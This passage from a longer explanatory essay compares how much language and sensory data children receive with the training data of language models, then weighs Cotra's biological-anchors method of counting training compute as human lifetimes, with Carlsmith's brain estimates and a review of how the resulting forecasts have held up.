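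GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% is good evidence that a trained model can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind in about as few actions as a successful first-time player, or fewer. The games are small and follow fixed rules, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that solving them amounts to AGI. The score also doesn't show that the model is as intelligent as a person on Chollet's definition. Showing that would require counting its training experience as well as the few hundred moves it made in each game.

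## Comparing the data a child receives with the data a model is trained on

A language model learns mostly from text before its first move in an ARC-AGI-3 game, so people often compare the size of its training set with the number of words a child hears. They usually conclude that models need many thousands of times more language than children do. The word counts are fairly reliable, but children also learn by seeing, touching and doing things, and by some counts of that experience, a child receives more data than the model.

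### How many words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day and 18 years, this gives:

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and that the gap is close to a million-fold. Published figures for open models are at the low end of that range, with 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At about three quarters of a word per token, 40 trillion tokens are 30 trillion words, or about 140,000 times the 18-year-old's total. A million-fold gap would require 280 trillion tokens.

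Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a range for the human side. Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, extrapolated from samples of what children hear:

| | Little language | A lot of language | A lot of language, plus two or three books a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard per month | 100,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total by age 5 | 6 million | 60 million | – |
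| Total by age 20 | 30 million | 200 million | 400 million |

The high monthly figure is based partly on Roy and colleagues' recordings of one child at home, and the low one on Bergelson and colleagues' comparison of recordings of North American babies. Gilkerson and colleagues' 2017 measurements fall in between, at a few million adult words a year for children up to age four.

Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour comes to just under a million words a month, so his typical person is at Frank's upper bound. Children at the lower bound hear about 200 words an hour, and Frank points out that they too can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

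Frank estimated the gap between the language data people receive and the data models are trained on at four to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, and at least three orders of magnitude even for the most literate adults. His comparison used GPT-3, trained on 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on about a trillion. Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 75,000 times as much data as a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week has received, and a million times as much as one who heard little speech.

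The gap between children's data and models' data has grown since 2023 because developers trained on more text, while the amount children receive has not changed. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show how much text a model needs to reach a particular level of skill. The largest training sets also cover law, chemistry, computer code and dozens of languages, which five-year-olds aren't expected to know.

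Popular comparisons are hard to use without the word counts behind them. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2,000 words an hour, that is about 1.1 trillion words. Llama 4 Scout's training set would take 2.6 million years. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes a training set of over a trillion words as 1,000 times what a typical 13-year-old has experienced. That implies the 13-year-old has come across about a billion words. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on child-sized data, allows 100 million, which the *Proceedings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) describe as roughly what human learners get.

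### Words, tokens and bits

An hour of talk at Patel's rate contains 2,000 words, or about 2,700 tokens. A transcript takes up about 11 kilobytes. A telephone-quality recording takes up 29 megabytes, more than 2,000 times as much, because it also captures the voices, pauses and background noise. A child hears the audio and a language model gets the transcript, so they receive the same amount of data when it is counted in words, but the child receives far more when it is counted in bytes.

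Even a transcript can be measured in two ways, by the storage it takes up or by the information it contains. If a model's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, storing each token takes 16 bits, because 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 options. But text contains less information than this because it is partly predictable. After "once upon a", for example, the next word adds almost no information because any reader could guess it. Accounting for this predictability, English contains roughly one bit of information per character, or about four bits per token. A training set of 40 trillion tokens therefore takes up 80 terabytes of storage but contains about 20 terabytes of information.

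The same number of words can also carry different amounts of content in different languages. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) let participants in the 2026 contest mix English, Dutch and Chinese, so they had to adjust the word limits by how many bytes each language takes to express the same content. By their figures, 100 megabytes of English correspond to about 105 of Dutch and 99 of Chinese. The adjustment is small for these languages, but there is no similar way to convert what a child sees into a number of words.

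### What a child sees

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a child gets far more data than a language model does. In a 2024 talk, he estimated that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, so a child receives about 1,150 terabytes of visual data in the 16,000 hours it is awake during its first four years. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 20 terabytes.

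The 2026 LessWrong post that converted AlphaStar's training into years extended this calculation to the age of 12 and corrected several of its inputs. Here is the effect of each change:

| Change | Child's visual data (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures at age 4 | 1,150 | 20 | 58 |
| Three times as long, to age 12 | 3,460 | 20 | 173 |
| More waking hours as children get older | 4,000 | 20 | 200 |
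| A 2026 training set of 40 trillion tokens | 4,000 | 80 | 50 |
| 10 bits a second per fibre instead of 80 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| Overlap between what the two eyes see | 300 | 80 | 4 |
| Information in the text instead of storage | 300 | 20 | 15 |

The rate per fibre makes the largest difference. The 10 bits come from an estimate, based on recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second. Because the two eyes' views overlap, the post counts two eyes as 1.2 times as informative as one.

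The last row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison because it measures information on both sides, but it probably still overstates the child's data relative to the model's. The figure of one bit per character for English excludes nearly everything predictable from the preceding text, while the retinal figure still counts repeated input, such as the same bedroom wall every morning. The post acknowledges this and concludes only that the two amounts are probably within a factor of about ten of each other.

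LeCun's own figures now also give the child a smaller lead. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese report from November 2026, he estimates that the optic nerve carries 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier rate. Over 16,000 hours that is about 115 terabytes, which he compares with 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese report on the same remarks, calculates that 20 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes at three bytes a token. On these figures, the four-year-old receives less than twice as much data as the model, down from 58 times as much on his earlier figures.

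He still concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI. He could argue from a ratio of 58 that language models had too little data, but with a ratio near one he has to argue that video teaches things text can't, and counting bytes doesn't support that claim.

Counted in tokens, the child again receives less data than the model. Patel roughly estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, with the senses included. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion, about 40 to 4,000 times as many. Designers of multimodal models, which take in images or sound as well as text, choose how many tokens represent each picture, so the estimate for a person depends on how coarsely they would divide up what a child sees.

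### Do the senses explain the gap?

Byrnes and Patel both reply that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain, though he notes that the calculation is controversial. If he is right, a blind 12-year-old has received about 3 terabytes at most, less than a sixth of the information in a large training set. The LessWrong post allots as much data to the other senses combined as to vision, which would give the blind child 300 terabytes. Byrnes also mentions deafblind people, whose case is harder to explain by counting data from another sense.

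This is strong evidence that children don't need huge amounts of visual data to become intelligent. It is weaker evidence against the idea that children learn words faster when they can connect them to things, because a blind child can still hold a cup, drink from it, drop it and hear it break while somebody says "cup". A text-only model has to work out what cups are from sentences that mention them. Frank lists this kind of grounding as one possible explanation of the gap.

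Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no count, and a child whose parents sign may see as much language as other children hear. Frank's lower bound is better evidence for this point, because children in the homes it describes can get by on about 30 million words by age 20.

Byrnes points out that a comparison that counts the child's visual data should also count the model's. Many current models train on enormous numbers of images, but the calculations above include only their text.

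### Evolution and the size of the genome

Another possible explanation is that a baby's brain starts with structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, a model's pretraining partly makes up for not having that start.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters and takes two bits to store, so the genome takes up about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a whole byte per letter.) He estimates that leading models have about five trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes even at one byte each, nearly 7,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit of DNA, and only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins.

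So evolution can't have set the strength of each connection. Patel thinks it instead found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what a learner is trying to get better at. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist Patel interviewed, thinks the loss functions matter more.

The genome argument rules out one form of inheritance, but a small amount of inherited structure could still greatly reduce the data needed. The game-playing program EMPA learned nearly as fast as people because its designers had built in a few compact assumptions about objects. Some developmental psychologists believe infants have similar "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that even abstract structure can help a language model. After they trained a model on 160 million tokens from cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to simple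 rules, it learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster. That gain is small compared with the 140,000-fold gap, but the rules for such a grid fit in a few lines of code.

### Would a brain-sized model need less data?

The brain's size could explain part of the gap in language, as it might in driving. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain, with 100 trillion synapses, is 20 times larger than a leading model with five trillion parameters.

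Nobody knows how many model parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell, which suggests that a synapse may be equivalent to several parameters. Byrnes objects that much of what happens in a cell may do nothing useful. Similarly, engineers use 22 parameters to model the physics of a transistor, even though it functions only as a switch in a computer.

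Patel's argument about an infinitely large model avoids the problem. Its formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to the results of many training runs in 2022, in the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
- **E** is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly.
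- **N** is the number of parameters.
- **D** is the number of tokens in the training data.
- **A**, **B**, **a** and **b** are constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. At the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more data reduce the loss equally. Adding 1% to N shrinks the term A/N^a by about a percent of itself, and adding 1% to D shrinks B/D^b by about b percent of itself. The best split therefore satisfies:

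a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

This makes the parameter term b/a times as large as the data term, so the two together are 1 + b/a times the data term. In an infinitely large model, the parameter term is zero, and the data term can grow by that factor before the loss gets worse. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of data can shrink by this factor:

saving = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving depends only on a and b, because the formula's other constants cancel out. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula and got a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which gives about 7-fold. Patel rounds the saving to tenfold.

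The result applies only to models with the best split. Developers often give small models much more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run, and this makes the parameter term relatively large. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants (A = 482 and B = 2,085), an infinitely large model could match the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with about 11 times less data, and the eight-billion-parameter version with about 165 times less. Patel's factor of ten is about right for the largest models, but a small model's size can account for much more of the data it needs.

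The formula also predicts a loss of 3.5 for an infinitely large model trained only on Patel's 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 33 equally likely next tokens. For the largest Llama 3.1, the formula predicts a loss of 1.9, equivalent to between six and seven equally likely tokens. The 3.5 figure is rough because the researchers fitted the formula mainly to runs with far more text than a childhood's worth.

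Developers can also train on the same text up to about four times and gain nearly as much as they would from fresh text. That would bring the total saving to about 34-fold, leaving a factor of about 4,000 out of the original 140,000. On this evidence, size explains part of the gap, but far from all of it. Either people learn in a way that the formula doesn't describe, or much of what they know comes from something other than words.

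### What each further skill costs

Whatever evolution contributes to human learning should matter less in this comparison once a model has finished pretraining, so Patel emphasizes what it takes to teach a trained model something new. For example, the data companies Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic paperwork for company mergers. Patel says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

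He makes a similar point about robots. People can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't get robots to do complex, open-ended work.

Models need so much data partly because of how networks store what they learn. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training a model on something new overwrites some of its existing knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly and separately in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes gradually. Language models have no equivalent, so developers train them in large batches before release instead of letting them learn a little from each day's work.

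The hiring shows what companies find worth paying for, which may be much more than a model needs. They want one system that handles the same task reliably for millions of customers. As Patel notes, they can spread the cost of a skill over billions of sessions, while no employer could justify spending that much to teach one person. A better test would give a trained model and a newly qualified person the same few examples of an unfamiliar task, then compare how well each does it a week later.

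### Models trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can study the gap more directly by giving a model only as many words as a child gets. BabyLM has done this since 2023, with separate limits of 100 million and 10 million words. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), its aims are partly practical, because ordinary pretraining is so expensive, and partly scientific, because a model that learns under more human-like conditions may help researchers learn more about people.

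The organisers provide a training set of 100 million words, though participants can use other text. The set includes 29 million words from transcripts of conversations with children and 26 million from children's stories. The rest is mostly film subtitles, articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and adult conversation.

Models needed surprisingly little data to learn grammar. One of the contest's main tests gives a model two sentences that differ in a single detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The winner of the 100-million-word track in 2023 was right about 85% of the time. Llama 2 did about equally well, but Meta had trained it on two trillion tokens, roughly 15,000 times as much text.

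The comparison leaves out a lot of repetition, much as the two-hour limit in Atari left out replayed games. Entrants in the early rounds could go over the same text hundreds of times, and in the 2024 results, more computation was associated with better performance. Since 2025, the organisers have limited models to about ten passes, so a model in the larger track reads at most a billion words in total. They still don't limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes. Choshen and colleagues justify this partly by saying that entries probably don't use more computation than a child's brain.

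*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners of that year's round changed the network's design or the training task. One winning model learned by filling in blanked-out text in several steps instead of always predicting the next word. The most popular approach, curriculum learning, was not among the most effective. It usually means starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, as adults might do with a child. *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a participant's article in The Transmitter about the first two rounds, is more positive about borrowing from human learning and adds that recombining the data in new ways can partly make up for having less of it.

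The contest has also tested two of Frank's explanations, the senses and social interaction. In the track with pictures, half of the words came with images, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. In the interaction track, a larger model could correct or score the learner's sentences. Some entries beat the baseline there, but none did better than the best text-only models. The larger models had trained on up to trillions of tokens, far more language than any parent has encountered, and those tokens didn't count towards the learner's limit.

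These are weak tests of how children learn, because training on captioned photographs is not much like handling a cup, and a parent's reply does more than correct grammar. But the tests do show that adding pictures or a teacher to a standard language model is not enough to close the gap.

Models trained at this scale fail most clearly at learning from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace some of their tests with ones that required the model to pick up a task from instructions or examples, but models trained on so little text couldn't do this reliably. Earlier research found that the ability appears after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and even ten passes over 100 million words amount to only about 1.3 billion tokens. Children learn new games from an explanation after hearing far fewer words than that.

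Frank made the same point to MIT Technology Review in August 2026. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes the interview, reports that toddlers begin to produce intelligible sentences after about 10 to 30 million words. "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator," Frank said. GPT-2 is a 2019 design that BabyLM uses as a deliberately naive baseline, so the best current methods would do better. But choosing the more grammatical of two sentences is much easier than producing sensible ones.

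The gap may therefore be small for grammar and very large for flexible reasoning. No single ratio can express that.

### Words from one child's point of view

In 2024, researchers at New York University trained a model on recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of six months and two years. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* reports that they gave the model video frames together with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. The recordings contained about 250,000 words. (The magazine calls them "different" words, but this must be the total, since nobody says that many different words to a baby.) At 2,000 words an hour, a child would hear that many in eight days.

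The network was generic, with no built-in knowledge of language. It learned to give matching frames and sentences similar internal representations, and mismatched ones different representations. The researchers tested it with a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet scored 67%.

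A simple learner can connect many common nouns with objects after very little experience, and without innate knowledge of grammar. The test didn't require it to understand a sentence or say anything. The researchers also gave it written transcripts, whereas a baby has to pick words out of a stream of sound. The child had also partly chosen what the learner saw, by turning towards the things that interested him.

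### The order in which words are learned

Children and models also learn words in different orders. Chang and Bergen (2022) tested a language model repeatedly during training to measure when it acquired each word. At each test, they calculated the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word where it occurs. Surprisal falls as the model learns, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to this fall to define when the model had acquired the word. They then compared these points in training with the ages at which children learn the same words.

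How often a word occurs affected the models' learning much more than children's. Early in training, the models mostly predicted common words such as "the" and "of", regardless of context. Children tend to say "ball" and "dog" long before "of", because words for things they can see or touch are easier for them to learn. Both children and models learned words more slowly if those words usually appeared in long sentences.

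In 2025, BabyLM added a test that compares the order in which models and children learn words, using a database of children's vocabularies called Wordbank. Some of the difference in order could come from how researchers measure it. Wordbank relies on parents' reports of the words their children know, and parents are more likely to notice a first "ball" than a first "of". A model's surprisal measures how well it predicts a word in context, and a child may be able to predict a word long before using it in a sentence.

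## Expressing training compute as human lifetimes

Word counts leave out how much computing a learner does with each word. Developers measure that computing in FLOP, so some forecasters have estimated how many FLOP a brain performs over a lifetime and compared the total with the FLOP used in a training run. By one common estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP equals the computing a brain does in 1,000 lifetimes.

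The idea grew out of older, simpler comparisons by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the brain's operations per second and forecast when computers would reach the same speed. Both recognised that a fast computer is useless without the right software. In machine learning, the software comes from training, which takes far more computation than using the finished system. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of a network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

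Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra means a model that could raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that wanted to know when such AI might arrive.

### A thousand lifetimes, or ten

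Cotra calls the most direct answer the lifetime anchor. She assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, a realistic size for a current run, is 1,000 times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of that year.

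The weak point is the brain estimate. Carlsmith considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, and the number of lifetimes moves by the same factor of 10,000:

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes if the brain does 10^13 per second | 10^15 per second | 10^17 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
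| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| A run of 10^27 | 10^27 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The other input, the length of time counted, matters little by comparison. Counting to age 18 instead of 32 and excluding eight hours of sleep a night would together cut the total by less than a factor of three.

Carlsmith's range comes mainly from counting signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second in total. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

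He also tried scaling up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and working out an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the laws of physics. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. At 10^21, the run of 10^27 FLOP would amount to 12 days of one person's life. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

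### Subjective seconds

A lifetime of computation differs from a lifetime of experience, and the two measures can give opposite impressions of the same model. Cotra measures experience in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so three or four words count as one subjective second for a language model, however quickly it processes them.

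OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. By Cotra's figures, a person reading without a break would need about 3,000 years to read that much, or roughly 100 lifetimes of 32 years. But the training took only about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what a brain would perform in one such lifetime at an estimated 10^15 FLOP per second. The two comparisons differ because GPT-3 performed only about 10^12 operations on the amount of text a person reads in a second, a thousandth of the brain's assumed rate.

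Cotra's main forecasts combine the two measures. She first estimates how many operations a transformative model would perform per subjective second, then how many subjective seconds of training it would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second.
- **H** is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
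- **P** is the number of parameters.
- **K** and **α** are constants that she estimated from theory and earlier training runs. Together with P, they give the number of horizons' worth of experience the model needs.

As an example, she estimates the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. People need hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F at 10^11 and P at 3 billion. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^10 hours of play:

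10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

(Her text gives the number of parameters as 10^11, but only 3 billion produces her result.) At 2020 prices, this would have cost $200 million, which she thought was why nobody had done it.

Models passed this amount of computation well before they could learn new games at a human pace. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 became the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, yet a year later the best models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Developers had spent most of that computation on predicting text rather than on practice at learning games, so this isn't a clean test of her estimate.

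### How long is the horizon?

Cotra calls the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, and the training compute required rises in proportion to that length. The horizon is short for predicting the next word, because the prediction can be checked immediately, but it may be long for running a company, where the results of a decision may take years to appear.

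Her argument for a long horizon starts from the gap in learning speed between people and machines. She expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and that researchers couldn't write such a learning method by hand, so training would have to find it, as evolution did. Evolution selected animals over generations lasting months or years, so telling which of two similar models learns better might take about that much experience too.

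There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A person can judge a model's action immediately, as a parent praises a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefits show. A long chain of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. Cotra puts a game of Dota at about 20 minutes, but notes that OpenAI Five got very good at it with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

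Real training mixes horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose that 80% of the training concerns behaviour lasting one second, 80% of the remainder concerns behaviour lasting ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 15 minutes. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Nobody knew which share was closer to the truth.

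Some readers of the draft couldn't work out the horizon's units. Cotra defines it as an amount of data, but the formula requires seconds. The result is in FLOP if H means subjective seconds per example and K × P^α is a number of examples. Converting data to seconds, however, requires the rate at which humans process that kind of data. Reading speed works for text. There is no obvious rate for data that people don't normally take in, such as the raw output of a particle detector, so the subjective second has no clear meaning for a model trained on it.

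### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra set out six hypotheses about how much computation a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020, and gave each a probability:

| Anchor | Median estimate (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
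| Neural network, horizon of months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the largest of these amounts would not be enough.

The lifetime anchor's median is 10,000 times the brain estimate of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra first raised the estimate 1,000-fold, an amount she calls somewhat arbitrary, because the models of the time already needed many lifetimes of data, because artifacts usually cost far more to make than their natural counterparts, and because babies may start with useful knowledge. She then ruled out amounts below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10^27, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have paid for it. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised the median another tenfold.

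For the three neural network anchors, Cotra assumed a model that does 10^16 operations per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The genome anchor assumes the same speed, a horizon of one to 32 years, and only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so if the genome anchor were right, a model that learns video games quickly would have cost under $3 million in 2020, but nobody had managed to build one.

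The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for much of the total. About 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and if each performs 10^4 FLOP per second, together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second, slightly more than all living humans do. Multiplied by 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

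Cotra thought this was probably more than enough. AlphaStar played StarCraft at Grandmaster level, although by the same accounting its entire training run equals less than a second of evolution, which would imply that it was no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

### What an operation is worth

Comparing a training run with a lifetime treats an operation in a chip and an operation in a brain as the same thing, which Carlsmith doesn't claim. His figure is the computing speed that would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and he denies that any one figure is uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. Better software might need much less speed. A computer also needs other things, such as memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his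 program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

Even among computers, the amount learned per operation depends on the training method. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate by Epoch AI that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took 1,000 lifetimes of computation in 2020 would take about 1.4 in 2026. The human lifetime used for comparison stays the same, so a model's "number of lifetimes" can't measure how efficiently machines learn unless we also know which year's methods were used.

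The starting point of a human lifetime is also hard to define. The lifetime anchor begins at birth, although babies may already have some inherited knowledge. If evolution's computation counts too, the run of 10^27 FLOP shrinks from 1,000 human lifetimes to 100 seconds of evolution. That surely understates the training run, since most of evolution's computation went into worms finding food rather than improving brain design. But the genome's small size doesn't show how much computation it would take to find one that works. The two starting points differ by a factor of 10^17, and no one has a principled way to choose a point between them.

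### What happened to the forecasts

Cotra converted an amount of computation into a date by projecting how quickly methods would improve, chip prices would fall and companies' spending would grow. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, she put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Google's PaLM passed the unadjusted lifetime figure that same year, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It did not transform the economy, which was consistent with Cotra's view from the start that the lifetime anchor was unlikely. This doesn't show that a lifetime of brain computation is too little, because if the brain needs 10^17 FLOP per second, PaLM's training compute equals what the brain does in less than ten months.

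Grok 4 is a tougher test of the lifetime anchor. Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 methods, and after five years of threefold annual improvement, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP are equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with those methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's adjusted median, yet world economic growth is still far below 30% a year. The same figure is about one-eightieth of the median for the shortest neural network horizon, so none of the other anchors has had a real test yet.

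Cotra's forecast dates became outdated sooner than her anchors did. By 2022 she had moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to her estimate of how fast methods improve, the part of the model she said she had researched least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, one halving every two to three years, because she expected a transformative task to be harder to optimise for. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

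With methods, spending and chip prices combined, Cotra's approach implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data implied 10.7-fold. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, effective computation would reach the 3 × 10^34 FLOP of Cotra's most likely anchor in about 2041 at the slower rate and 2031 at the faster one.

The brain estimate matters much less to these dates than to the number of lifetimes in a training run. Cotra estimated that a tenfold change in the brain's speed changes the required computation about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more data. An error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate therefore changes the computation by a factor of 10,000, but at a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year this moves the date by only four years. A forecaster can tolerate that shift, but the same error is too large for someone who wants to know whether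 a model had ten lifetimes of training or 1,000.

Critics had anticipated part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that, despite its complexity, the model mostly depended on the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned in passing that its forecast for better methods rested on a single paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has replaced the training of large networks, though he was right that 2050 looked too late. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but thought the method was useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might come.

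*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* dismisses the shortest-horizon anchor too quickly. It argues that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still aren't AGI. But the horizon is the amount of experience it takes to judge a change during training, which is different from the length of the tasks a system can do. If anything, a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can work through an hours-long task is evidence that training with short horizons can achieve a lot.

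Other forecasters kept Cotra's training requirement but changed other parts of the forecast. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth figures, it gave 2030. GATE, a later Epoch AI model whose training requirement also comes from the biological anchors, gives 2034.

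*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, describes the record of brain-based forecasts as surprisingly good. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted that AGI would come in the late 2020s, which is close to what many forecasters now expect. Other predictions missed badly. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg based their dates on the speed of the brain without estimating the compute needed for training, so even an accurate date would be weak evidence that the comparison itself is sound.

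The AI Futures model still projects the growth of training computation, but it no longer uses the brain to estimate how much is enough. Its makers think AI systems' test results now provide better evidence, so they extrapolate from METR's time horizons.

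## Task time, and how it differs from learning time

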